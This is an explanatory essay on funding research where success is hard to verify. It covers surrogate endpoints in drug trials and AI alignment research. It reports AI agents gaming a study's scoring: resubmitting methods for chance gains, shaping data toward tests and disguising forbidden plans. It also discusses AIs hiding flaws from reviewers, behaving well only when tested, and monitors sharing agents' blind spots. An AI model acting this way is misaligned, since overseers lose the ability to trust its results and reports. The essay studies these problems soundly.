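A useful proxy has to predict how patients will fare on a treatment, so it isn't enough that sicker people have more amyloid. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a proxy should account for a treatment's whole effect on patients, but few proxies meet that standard. Researchers now usually compare many randomised trials to see whether the treatments that changed the proxy most also helped patients most. The Institute for Progress notes that, by this test, a delay in tumour growth predicts survival well in advanced colorectal cancer but poorly in breast cancer.

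Regulators often accept much weaker evidence. The Institute cites a 2024 review of 37 proxies for chronic diseases other than cancer. The reviewers found no published analysis that pooled trials in this way for 22 of the proxies, and only three had consistently strong support. Baker and Kramer (2012) warn in *Surrogate Endpoint Analysis* that any proxy trial relies on an extrapolation nobody can verify, and that small trials are especially sensitive to errors in that extrapolation.

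Choosing drugs for their effect on the proxy can also make it a worse predictor of whether they help patients. Merck's verubecestat blocked an enzyme that cells need to make amyloid, and it cut the amyloid in patients' spinal fluid by more than half. In a trial on people with very early disease, those on the higher dose did worse on cognitive tests than those on placebo. The drug evidently had some harmful effect that measuring amyloid could not reveal. The more compounds a company screens for amyloid alone, the more likely it is to pick one like this.

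A hypothetical example shows the cost of a poor proxy. Suppose there are 1,000 untested compounds, 2% of which would slow the disease. Each compound that passes the proxy check enters a phase 3 trial, which costs $300 million and always gives the correct result.

| Proxy check | Working drugs that pass | Useless drugs that pass | Share of trials that succeed | Trial cost per working drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
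| None | 20 of 20 | 980 of 980 | 2% | $15 billion |
| Poor: passes 80% of working drugs and 30% of useless ones | 16 | 294 | 5% | $5.8 billion |
| Good: passes 80% and 5% | 16 | 49 | 25% | $1.2 billion |
| Poor, after companies design drugs to pass it: 95% and 90% | 19 | 882 | 2% | $14.2 billion |

Even the poor proxy is much better than none, as long as the drugs that pass it still go through trials. But 294 of those 310 trials fail, and nearly all the savings disappear once companies learn to design drugs to do well on the proxy. If the regulator approves drugs on the poor proxy alone, as it did with aducanumab, patients get 294 useless drugs along with the 16 that work.

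### How slow trials divert private money

A US patent lasts 20 years from filing, and companies usually file before they test a drug in people. If a company files just before the 110 months of Alzheimer's trials and review, it has about 11 years left to sell the drug without competition. A prevention trial that took five years longer would leave about six, although US law gives some companies back part of the time lost to trials and review. Companies routinely pay over $100 million for vouchers that shorten FDA review by four to six months, according to the Institute for Progress.

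Budish, Roin and Williams looked for this effect in cancer research in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015). Cancer trials usually have to show that patients live longer, so they take longer for cancers with longer survival times. A company paid for a three-year trial for prostate cancer that had spread, while the US National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial for prostate cancer that had not.

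Budish and colleagues matched trials registered from 1973 to 2011 with survival data for 201 groups of patients, each with a particular cancer at a particular stage. Groups with a five-year survival rate ten percentage points higher had about 8.7% fewer trials. They found more than 17,000 trials for cancers that had returned, but only about 500 for preventing cancer.

To test whether early cancers offer fewer promising ideas, Budish and colleagues looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, for which the FDA accepts blood counts and related measures as proxies. At a given survival rate, these cancers had 112% more trials than others, and longer survival didn't reduce the number. From this comparison they estimate that shortening the wait by one year raises research investment by 7% to 23%.

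Public funders also prefer quick results, but less strongly than private ones. For each ten-percentage-point rise in the survival rate, the number of publicly funded trials fell by about 9% and the number of privately funded trials by about 13%. Public funders paid for essentially all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor. Budish and colleagues estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the delays.

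Budish and colleagues used a registry run by the National Cancer Institute. In *Biases in Characterization of Oncology Trials for Policy Decisions*, Barker says it contains only trials that the institute sponsors, which are not a random sample. Barker prefers a national registry to which companies must report by law. The sampling problem is serious for the comparison of public and private trials, especially since the sponsor was missing for about half of them. But Barker doesn't show that the link between survival and research disappears in the national registry. The missing trials would create a false link only if they were disproportionately for patients who live longer.

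*Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs* raises another objection, that companies sponsor many trials for breast, prostate and colorectal cancer, where survival is fairly good. But these cancers are very common, and the pattern that Budish and colleagues found persists after they allow for the number of patients.

The comparison with blood cancers is more persuasive, but blood cancers differ from solid tumours in ways that may make them easier to treat. Budish and colleagues reply that both kinds of cancer had similar numbers of trials in the groups with the poorest survival, where a proxy saves little time. *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (American Economic Association, 2015) reports that from 1973 to 2003 survival improved for both mild and deadly blood cancers, while for other cancers it improved mostly for the deadliest.

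Proxies may save less time than people expect. Researchers at Oregon Health & Science University estimated that measuring delays in tumour growth saves an average of 11 months and measuring tumour shrinkage saves 19, according to the medical news site the limbic. They thought these savings too small to justify the less reliable evidence. On Budish and colleagues' estimate, saving 19 months would raise investment by 11% to 36%, which is worthwhile only if the proxy is sound. The case for a proxy is much stronger in Alzheimer's prevention, where it could save most of a decade.

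### What a funder can pay for

Public money is well suited to validating proxies, because a company that paid for the work would also be helping its competitors. But validation can be slow. The Institute for Progress describes a project to qualify bone density as a proxy in osteoporosis trials, which began in 2013. The FDA accepted the proxy only in December 2025, although the data already existed from decades of trials. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* proposes that public agencies also recheck proxies already in use and retire those that fail.

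Each completed Alzheimer's trial supplies only one comparison between a change in the proxy and a change in patients, so validating a proxy requires several of the long trials it is meant to replace. The antibody trials give some support for amyloid as a proxy, since lecanemab and donanemab cleared a great deal of it and slowed decline, while gantenerumab cleared less than planned and failed. That evidence doesn't apply to a drug like diranersen, which works differently. A funder can speed up validation fairly cheaply by requiring every trial it supports to measure several possible proxies and share the data.

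Paying for a long trial directly makes most sense when no company will fund it, as with many prevention trials and with trials of drugs whose patents have expired. The funder has to commit for a decade or more and may get a negative result, as in the A4 trial.

Cheaper trial platforms would help with every kind of drug. *Alzheimer's disease drug development pipeline*, from 2019, found that phase 3 trials of drugs meant to slow the disease took 269 weeks on average from the start to the final measurement of the main outcome, but treated each patient for only 112 weeks. Recruiting patients takes up much of the remaining time. A permanent network of clinics with a list of willing volunteers could shorten recruitment, and blood tests could replace many of the scans used to select patients. Several drugs can also share one placebo group. With 600 patients per group, testing four drugs separately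 takes 4,800 patients, while testing them together takes 3,000.

A platform is probably the best of the three to fund first, even though it can't shorten the 18 months of treatment. It lowers the cost of the long trials, which produce the data needed to validate a proxy.

AI-designed drugs make this more urgent. Suppose companies can run ten phase 3 trials a year and choose compounds with the poor proxy from the table. They will find about one working drug every two years. If AI triples the number of compounds without improving them, the queue gets three times longer and the rate of discovery stays the same. If AI instead raises the share of compounds that work from 2% to 6%, companies will find about three working drugs every two years. But AI systems learn fastest from results that arrive quickly, which in this field means proxies. If they mainly learn to design drugs that pass the poor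 proxy, as in the last row of the table, companies will find only about one working drug every five years.

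## AI alignment research, where no test of success is agreed

Researchers in AI alignment try to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, including when nobody is watching and when a system is more capable than its supervisors. They have no agreed test of success. An Alzheimer's trial takes years, but doctors, companies and regulators agree that it has to show that treated patients decline more slowly.

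Some failures are easy to test for. To find out whether a chatbot gives in to users who insist on something false, a researcher can send it a few hundred false statements and count how often it agrees. The failures that matter most are much harder to test for. Suppose a company wants to know whether its system would copy itself to outside computers if it could do so undetected. Giving it a real opportunity would be dangerous, and if the opportunity is fake, the system may recognise the test and behave well only for that reason.

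Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave, and measurements of what happens inside a model. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that somebody then has to judge how much these results reveal about a system in real use. The substitutes are proxy checks, like the amyloid scan, which can eventually be compared with how patients fare. In alignment, the outcome that would show a proxy to be wrong may be the disaster the research was supposed to prevent.

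### Leike's case that checking is easier

In 2022 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed handing most alignment research to AI systems while people concentrate on evaluating it. His plan depends on evaluation being easier than generation, which he argues is true in many areas of life in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022). Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could never play in, buyers can compare smartphones they couldn't build, and an employer spends far less time judging an employee's work than the employee spends doing it.

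His most relevant example is the NeurIPS conference. Writing a paper for it takes at least 1,000 hours, and four reviewers spend a total of about 12 hours checking it, so the verification ratio is about 1/80. When two committees judged the same papers independently, they agreed on 77% of the decisions.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, interpret the same kind of evidence much less favourably, noting that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been run again. Both descriptions can be accurate. If two committees each accept 25 papers out of 100 and disagree about 23, then each rejects 11 or 12 of the 25 papers the other accepts. Two committees choosing at random would still agree about 62.5% of the time, because both would reject most papers. This kind of reviewing is therefore better than chance,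 but by less than 77% agreement suggests, and committees that agree can both be wrong.

Leike adds that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, human researchers would struggle too, because anyone who found a solution could not convince other developers that it worked. This is a good reason to want better evaluation, but it doesn't show that evaluation is easy.

### Claims about every input

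The intuition that checking is easier than solving comes largely from problems like factoring, which computer scientists group together because their solutions are easy to check. People also prefer to delegate work when they can judge the result, so their everyday experience of delegating overrepresents jobs that are easy to check.

Other problems have solutions that are easier to produce than to check. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it stops. A computer can multiply two 130-digit primes almost instantly, but as far as anyone knows, someone who sees only the product would have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. That would take about as much work as factoring RSA-260. The claim that an AI system will never deceive its users is also hard to check, because it covers every situation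 the system might meet.

One reply is that a checker can refuse difficult cases. Someone who needs a program that stops can ask for one that obviously stops and reject any other. Someone who produced a number by multiplying two primes can supply the primes as a certificate. And if the producer fully explains a reliable method, a checker can repeat it, so checking need not take more work than generating.

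This reply is sound, but insisting on evidence means rejecting some correct work. Leike would discard the work of a system that has a reliable hunch but can't explain it. Suppose 20 out of 100 proposals would work, but only five come with evidence that people can follow. A funder who accepts only those five pays four times as much for each working proposal. The extra cost may be worth paying, but it grows if the best ideas are also the hardest to explain.

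### Checks that face an adversary

Unlike most scientists who submit papers, an AI system with aims of its own might deliberately try to get an error past a reviewer. It could put all its effort into hiding one flaw, while the reviewer would have to search everything it wrote.

Leike acknowledges that writing code again from scratch could be easier than finding a flaw deliberately hidden in it. He mentions that someone can plant a hidden weakness in a model by controlling only the random numbers used to train it, and a reviewer who doesn't know this won't think to look there. The reviewer also can't safely run suspicious code to see what happens.

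A second AI system could search for flaws, and people could then judge the ones it reports. Confirming a specific flaw usually takes much less work than finding it, which is also the idea behind OSVerify. In computer security, a person who claims to have found a weakness can prove it by breaking in. In contests for writing harmful code that looks harmless, outsiders can often recognise the trick once someone points it out.

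A reviewer who finds and fixes ten flaws still doesn't know whether an eleventh remains. The scarcity of known examples of flaws too subtle for people to recognise isn't very reassuring, because people would tend to overlook them. Researchers could investigate this problem in software, where a successful attack shows that a weakness is real. They could measure how many real weaknesses take an expert one hour, ten hours or 100 hours to confirm after somebody has described them.

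Whether an imperfect check is good enough depends on what happens when it fails. Suppose one in 100 pieces of AI-written research contains a planted flaw, and review catches 90% of those flaws. Out of 1,000 pieces, ten are flawed and one of those gets through. The loss is a few weeks of work if that piece proposes a bad benchmark, but even one flawed piece may be too many if it contains the method for training the next, more powerful system.

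### Sorting research by how people can judge it

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of work in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Some tasks only require raising a number, such as a model's score on an honesty test. Other work resembles ordinary science, in which researchers run experiments and argue about what the results mean. The third kind is conceptual research, on questions such as what it would mean for a machine to have a goal. People can evaluate conceptual research mainly by thinking about it, which Carlsmith considers a comparatively weak method.

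Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about evaluating experimental alignment research, because people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science. In a reply to a reader, he contrasts the record in biology, physics and computer science with the poorer one in philosophy and predictions about the future. He would first automate research that experiments or formal proofs can check, do a great deal of it, and use the results to help automate the rest. He thinks this approach has a real chance of working, though it could fail in many ways.

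Bowkis and colleagues are less confident that the record of ordinary science will apply to alignment research. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until later experiments corrected them. Their mistake lasted for decades but did little harm. People who wrongly conclude that a powerful AI system is safe may release it before anyone finds the mistake.

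The paper's other main topic is how to combine many results into one verdict. Suppose ten studies each suggest that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI models behave, and that theory has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5%. Studies written by copies of one AI system are especially likely to share mistakes, because the copies have the same training.

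Errors in AI-written research may also be harder to spot, even if the AI doing the research is not trying to deceive anyone. Bowkis and colleagues explain that training a system to win people's approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. Some mistakes may also be unlike human ones. For example, a system might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model it is testing that this is a test.

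Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, reports that his team spent much of 2025 on tasks whose results are hard to judge and made little progress. But he says that several areas of alignment now have a usable measure. One is automated auditing, in which one AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the transcript. He also says that decisions based on research taste take up only a very small fraction of his team's time. If that fraction is 5%, automating everything else could make research up to 20 times faster, but a short decision can determine whether the other 95% is worth doing.

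Leike also thinks people need only build an AI researcher about as good as themselves, whose work they can still read, and trust it to align its successors. They then wouldn't have to check the alignment of a superhuman system directly. This makes the immediate problem easier, but they would still have to decide when the AI researcher deserved their trust.

### Ten failures with a score

In August 2026 Anthropic published the best evidence so far that AI systems can do alignment research when there is a score to improve. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten failures, including deception, flattery, leaking private information and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and could see one another's results. They read the literature,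 proposed ways to retrain a small model, and tried each one in about half an hour on a single processor.

A method's score on each test was the share of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. A method that raises a model from 60% to 90% closes three-quarters of the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the test scores, so a method that left even one test unimproved scored zero overall. The agents never saw the test questions. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, and methods that copied answers from a stronger model.

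The agents found improvements for all ten failures. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. They also beat the original model on another test the agents hadn't known about, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the AI's best method closed 85% of the gap, while the human ideas closed 20% on average. Comparing the AI's best with the human average overstates the AI's advantage. Anthropic puts the advantage over the best human proposal at 20%.

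The researchers also couldn't test and revise their ideas. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the score and left the model's other abilities intact. An agent whose idea failed in this way could try again. The winning AI method was the best of about 150, so its score exaggerates its quality. If the scores of 150 equally good methods varied by chance with a standard deviation of three points, the highest would be about eight points above the average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and don't treat the comparison as a direct contest.

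Chen and colleagues estimated that an agent cost about $4 an hour, and they paid human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost at most $960, excluding processors, and produced about 150 scored methods. One researcher's eight hours, which produced one idea, cost $1,200. The agents could produce scored methods at this price because someone had already built the tests.

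Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Other agents built training data to resemble the test or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these attempts produced a method that the study reported. But the monitor that looked for cheating was a copy of Claude Opus 4.8, as the agents were, so it may have had the same blind spots. It also relied on agents revealing their intentions in their written reasoning, and Anthropic warns that future models may not do this.

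In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is less convincing than the main result, because the final score came from the same audit on which the agent had been trying to improve the score.

The study provides little evidence about failures that have no test. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations, a test with 1,000 conversations will almost certainly miss it, and an agent will have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues list rare and unknown failures, and failures that appear only after days of work, as limits of their approach. They also didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an earlier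 Anthropic project in which agents outperformed people at training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. That problem also had a score, so the project provides little evidence about failures without one.

### Two papers without a score

Kirgis and colleagues tested what happens when an agent has to decide what would count as an answer. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the main research question from each of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 to spend on running the model. One question was about how the "personas" of language models work, and the other about detecting when a model that analyses tables is given unfamiliar data. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

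The agents did all the engineering, repairing faulty computing setups and running hundreds of experiments, and wrote two complete papers. The graders rejected both, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They thought the agents' opening ideas were reasonable and much like the graders' own early ideas. But the agents abandoned the ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments and then wrote up the failures as findings, which one grader called "a huge leap".

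| | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Task | Reduce a known failure | Answer an open research question |
| Time allowed | 48 hours | Six days |
| Spending on the model | At most $960 per failure | Less than $1,500 per paper |
| Who or what judged the result | Tests and an automated audit | Authors of the original papers |
| Result | Improvement on all ten failures | Both papers rejected |

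The same model did well with a score and badly without one, which fits Carlsmith's division. But the standards also differed, since beating an idea that someone wrote in a day is easier than writing a paper fit for a leading conference. And Kirgis and colleagues studied AI research in general, not alignment.

The agents' own automated reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the graders later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, although more than half of the money was left. Kirgis and colleagues saw this as a sign that AI may be better at judging research than at doing it. But they also noted that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

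Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar faults, so the faults are less likely to come from one model or its software. But Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, and a more capable model may do better.

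Careful grading took an expert days, which is why there were only two papers. If a grader spent three eight-hour days on a paper at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, checking it cost $3,600, more than twice the cost of running the model that wrote it. The graders had also spent months on the same question. Few conceptual papers in alignment will have a reader that well prepared, and two such readers may still disagree.

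### What alignment funders can choose

Large funders also invite research on problems that have no numerical measure of success. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project opened in 2025 with about £15 million and invited proposals from fields as different as complexity theory, economics and cognitive science. Coefficient Giving, an American funder called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, offered about $40 million that year for 21 areas of technical safety research, including both experiments and theory. However, a list of eligible topics doesn't show how a funder ranks proposals, and a panel that wants to defend its choices may still prefer proposals with measurable results.

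Bowkis and colleagues list dividing resources among research directions as another task that people judge poorly. Leike wrote in 2022 that choosing better problems might by itself make alignment research much more effective. He added that choosing problems was the part he would least like to leave to AI systems unless he was confident they were aligned.

Where a good test exists, the case for a large grant is getting weaker. This work costs less than $1,000 per failure, so AI companies can easily pay for it, and they have a commercial reason to fix failures that their customers notice. Anthropic has also released its software for running the agents, so a university can repeat the work cheaply on other models. A charity or government can add more by paying for tests of failures that companies have overlooked or would rather not measure.

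The next grant is probably best spent on methods of evaluation, because every later project can use them and a funder can test whether they work. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of research while another team, helped by AI, looks for them. If the second team finds 70 out of 100, the funder can estimate how many errors of that kind reviewers miss. The main weakness of this test is that people choose the errors, which may not resemble the mistakes an AI system would make. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest giving non-experts a problem that experts can already judge, to see which methods bring the non-experts' verdicts and the experts' closer together. Kirgis and colleagues' approach is reusable too, since researchers keep writing new papers.

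Conceptual work is the hardest to fund well. Leike complains that the best available sign of progress is the opinion of other researchers, who mostly disagree. But somebody has to work out what the tests should measure, and a funder who supports only measurable work is assuming that existing tests measure the right things.

Averaging the experts' scores is a poor way to choose among such proposals. Suppose four experts give one proposal 7, 7, 7 and 7 out of 10, and another 10, 10, 3 and 3. The first has the higher average, 7 to 6.5, although nobody is excited by it and two experts think the second is outstanding. If the experts belong to rival schools of thought, averaging will keep favoring work that none of them strongly dislikes. The funder could instead give each expert a small budget to spend alone. Some of that money would go to bad ideas, and it might take years to find out which,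 but the projects would be less likely to depend on the same assumption. The funder could also ask each researcher to finish by describing an experiment that somebody else could run and whose result could count against the idea.

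## Whether to favour problems that are easy to check

Funders in most fields, including alignment, have to choose between work with a clear test of success and work without one. Some people advise them to favour problems whose answers are easy to check, because the money then buys more confirmed answers. Others recommend hard-to-check problems because other people avoid them.

### The case for easy checks

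A budget of $10 million buys 20 confirmed answers if checks are cheap enough to keep the average cost of each at $500,000, but only four if expensive checks raise that average to $2.5 million.

Quick checks also limit the damage from wrong answers. A team that spends $200,000 a year building on a wrong result loses $50,000 if the error is found after three months, and $2 million if it is found after ten years. Peirce's preference for cheap tests fits this reasoning, since an early failure leaves money for the next idea.

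A funder can hold researchers accountable for results that anyone can check. When nobody can tell whether a project succeeded, the next grant is more likely to depend on the applicant's reputation.

All three arguments are sound, but they are based only on the number of confirmed answers. They leave out how much the answers matter and whether somebody else would have found them anyway.

### Wei's prediction about AI

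In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei claimed that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. His reasoning is based on reinforcement learning, in which an AI system makes many attempts, receives a score for each, and adjusts itself to score higher. The system learns fastest when it receives scores quickly and each score provides a lot of information about the quality of the attempt.

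Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to check in this sense. The table applies them to two of his examples: finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons with sides of length 1, and finding out whether a diet of only bison and broccoli is healthy.

| Condition | Packing hexagons | Testing the diet |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes, a smaller outer hexagon | Only partly; people may care about weight, energy or lifespan |
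| A check takes seconds | Yes | No, it takes years |
| Many solutions can be checked at once | Yes | Only with many groups of volunteers |
| The check closely tracks quality | Yes | No, because people differ and don't always keep to diets |
| Solutions can be ranked from better to worse | Yes, by size | Only roughly |

Google's AlphaEvolve has made progress on the hexagon problem and others like it. Wei describes the system as a very clever form of guess-and-check.

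The words "possible to solve" make Wei's claim hard to refute, because an unsolved problem may be impossible. But he also makes a riskier prediction, that AI will solve every solvable problem that meets all five conditions within the next few years. Many famous problems don't meet the fifth. Checking a wrong factor of RSA-260, for example, doesn't show how close it was. Wei replies that developers can average pass-or-fail results over many problems. That helps when training a system on thousands of problems it sometimes solves, but not when working on a single problem where every attempt has failed.

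The record for 2026 mostly supports him. In March, Tao told Patel that AI had helped solve about 50 of some 1,100 Erdős problems, but that solutions by AI alone had then stopped. Three attempts to run leading models on every problem had found only minor observations and some solutions already in print. The pause ended in May, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced new solutions.

Wei adds that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work beforehand. Competition problems are trivial to mark with an answer key, and a programmer with a good set of test cases can check code without reading every line. A funder can therefore pay for this kind of preparation to make a problem one that AI is likely to solve.

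But a funder could take his prediction either as a reason to fund easily checked problems, because progress there will be fast, or as a reason not to, because the progress will happen anyway.

### Investing in what nobody can measure yet

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) advise investors to avoid work that is easy to check and to put capital into "what is not yet measurable", including long-term research and technology whose real-world results are slow and expensive to observe. They expect AI to make any work with a clear measure of success very cheap, so that profits move to whatever stays scarce.

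The argument compares two costs. The cost of automating a task is its difficulty divided by the available computing power, so doubling the computing power halves the cost. A fuller version also divides by the stock of knowledge. The cost of verifying the result is an expert's wage multiplied by the time an error would take to appear, divided by the expert's experience. The time matters because somebody remains responsible for the result until the error appears.

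Suppose an expert earns $100 an hour and has an experience rating of 4, and an error would take 40 hours to show. Verification then costs $100 × 40 / 4 = $1,000. An expert with twice the experience would halve that cost at the same wage, but would save nothing at twice the wage. If the error took four years to show, verification by the first expert would cost about $877,000, even if the expert spent only an afternoon checking.

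In this model, a firm automates a task when automation costs less than a worker's wage, and can afford to verify the result when the check costs less than a set budget. These two limits divide work into four zones. The research examples in the table are illustrations and don't come from the paper.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone, such as finding a proof that Lean can check | Runaway Risk Zone, such as proposing diets |
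| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone, such as repairing a rare instrument | Pure Tacit Zone, such as choosing a field's direction for the next 30 years |

As computing power grows, tasks move from the bottom row to the top. If the cost of checking doesn't fall as well, more work ends up in the Runaway Risk Zone, where firms are tempted to use AI's output unchecked.

Catalini and colleagues assume the shapes of both curves and don't fit them to data. They also take wages, the checking budget and the growth of computing power as given. Every task eventually becomes cheap to automate in their model because they divide the cost by computing power. Their formula for verification is also doubtful for research, since most of the cost of an Alzheimer's trial is for patients and clinics, and more experience doesn't let a doctor finish an 18-month trial sooner.

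The claim that verification will stay scarce also depends partly on how verification is defined. Catalini and colleagues count a check as ordinary automated work once a machine can do it against a fixed measure. A Lean check would therefore not count as verification under their definition, although it is a large part of what mathematicians need.

Advice to investors may not suit a research funder. An investor wants profits that rivals can't take away, so Catalini and colleagues recommend buying into firms with private records of failures and outcomes. A public funder usually wants everybody to have such records. Their advice to governments fits better, because they recommend that governments pay for certified datasets, registries of outcomes and shared formats for reporting failures, which companies would otherwise keep to themselves.

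Catalini and colleagues also want investors to support work that makes unmeasured things verifiable. This is close to what Wei says about answer keys and test cases, and it makes the paper less opposed to easy checking than it first appears.

### What a grant adds

A better argument for funding hard-to-check problems is based on how much sooner a grant produces an answer. A grant brings the answer forward by only a few months if other people will soon solve the problem cheaply, but it may do so by years if nobody else is working on it.

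Suppose a funder is comparing two problems. A right answer to either is worth $5 million a year from the day somebody confirms it.

| | Easily checked problem | Hard-to-check problem |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of producing a candidate | $0.9 million | $1 million |
| Cost of checking it | $0.1 million | $2 million |
| Chance that it is right | 80% | 20% |
| Confirmed answer with the grant | After six months | After five years |
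| Confirmed answer without the grant | After one year | After 15 years |
| Expected value added | $2 million | $10 million |
| Value added per dollar | $2.00 | $3.33 |

The grant for the hard-to-check problem has a 20% chance of bringing the answer forward by ten years. Those years are worth $50 million, so the grant adds $10 million on average. If a funder ignored what other people would do, they would compare an 80% chance of success for $1 million with a 20% chance for $3 million, and rate the easily checked problem 12 times as good per dollar.

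The hard-to-check problem is still the better choice if the funder discounts later benefits at 3%, returning about $2.50 per dollar. Without discounting, the easily checked problem is better if the hard-to-check one has less than a 12% chance of success, rather than the assumed 20%. The easily checked problem is also better if other people would take more than 16 months to solve it, rather than the assumed year, because the grant would then bring the answer forward by more than ten months instead of six.

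Both inputs are hard to estimate, especially the chance of success in a field where researchers rarely confirm their answers. A problem may also be neglected because other funders examined it and found good reasons to avoid it.

Easily checked problems can be neglected too. Tao told Patel that almost all of the 50 Erdős problems solved with AI had received practically no earlier work. He would like mathematicians to compile much broader collections of problems, because AI systems can try thousands while human experts concentrate on a few. Companies have an obvious reason to attempt famous problems, but much less reason to attempt an obscure one that matters to a few hundred patients. A funder should therefore find out who is working on a problem instead of inferring it from how easy the answers are to check.

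### Whether the criterion favours small questions

A common objection to favouring checkable work is that researchers will choose questions small enough to settle before the grant runs out. Carnehl and Schneider (2021) model a related problem mathematically in *A Quest for Knowledge*. They treat questions as points along a line and assume that neighbouring questions have similar answers, much as the height of the ground at one spot is a good guide to its height a metre away but not a kilometre away.

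In the model, uncertainty about an answer grows with its distance from what people already know. At a point 2 km from the only known height, the uncertainty (measured as a variance) is 2 units. A second known height 2 km away on the other side cuts it to 1. A discovery therefore also improves people's guesses about everything between it and earlier discoveries. The immediate benefit is greatest at an intermediate distance, because a discovery very close to existing knowledge adds little and one very far away leaves a wide gap in which guesses are still poor.

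Carnehl and Schneider find that researchers choose questions that are too close to existing knowledge, because distant ones take more effort and mostly benefit whoever comes next. A funder can do better by paying for a "moonshot", a discovery so far from existing knowledge that it has little immediate use. Later researchers fill the gap, and their work is more valuable than it would otherwise have been. This works only if society is patient and research takes neither very little nor very much effort.

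In this model, everyone can easily recognise a right answer, yet researchers still choose questions that are too small. Easy checking therefore can't be the only cause of small questions, and a funder who stopped favouring it would still have to encourage ambition in some other way.

There is some evidence that researchers behave like this. Carnehl and Schneider cite a 2015 study in which Foster and colleagues found that conservative research strategies were more common than risky ones in biomedical chemistry. But the study compared familiar work with novel work, rather than easy checks with hard ones. A chemist may be able to test an unusual compound as quickly as a familiar one.

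Evidence about funders is harder to find. The closest is work on cancer trials by Budish and colleagues, which found that both public and private funders less often supported trials for cancers whose outcomes take longer to observe. This is good evidence that funders prefer quick results, but not that they prefer small questions, since a drug for a fast-moving cancer can matter a great deal.

Patel draws a more speculative comparison from history, asking why Darwin published his theory of evolution 172 years after Newton published his theory of gravity, although natural selection seems the simpler idea. One explanation Patel gives is that Newton could test his equations against the Moon's orbit, whereas Darwin had to accumulate indirect evidence. The Roman poet Lucretius had suggested something similar to Darwin's theory in the first century BC, but he had no experiment that would make people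 take notice. Another explanation is that Darwin needed geologists to show how old the Earth was. Alfred Russel Wallace reached the same theory at about the same time as Darwin, which suggests that the missing groundwork mattered at least as much as the lack of a quick test.

### Heliocentrism

The idea that the Earth goes round the Sun took a very long time to confirm. The Greek astronomer Aristarchus proposed it in the third century BC. If he was right, nearby stars should seem to shift against distant ones over the year, as a lamp post shifts against the houses behind it when a person walks past. Nobody could see this shift, called stellar parallax.

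Supporters of heliocentrism could reply only that the stars were too far away for parallax to be visible. The Vatican Observatory explains that, given what astronomers then knew, stars that distant also had to be enormous, so the missing parallax was a serious objection. Friedrich Bessel measured parallax in 1838, about 2,100 years after Aristarchus and 295 years after Nicolaus Copernicus revived heliocentrism in 1543. The shift was about a third of an arcsecond. The best instruments of the 1500s could measure angles to about one arcminute, nearly 200 times larger.

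Tao and Patel both say that Copernicus's theory made less accurate predictions than the older system of Ptolemy, in which everything goes round the Earth. Tao considers Copernicus's theory much simpler, but Patel disputes this, because Copernicus rejected one of Ptolemy's mathematical devices and had to add extra small circles to replace it.

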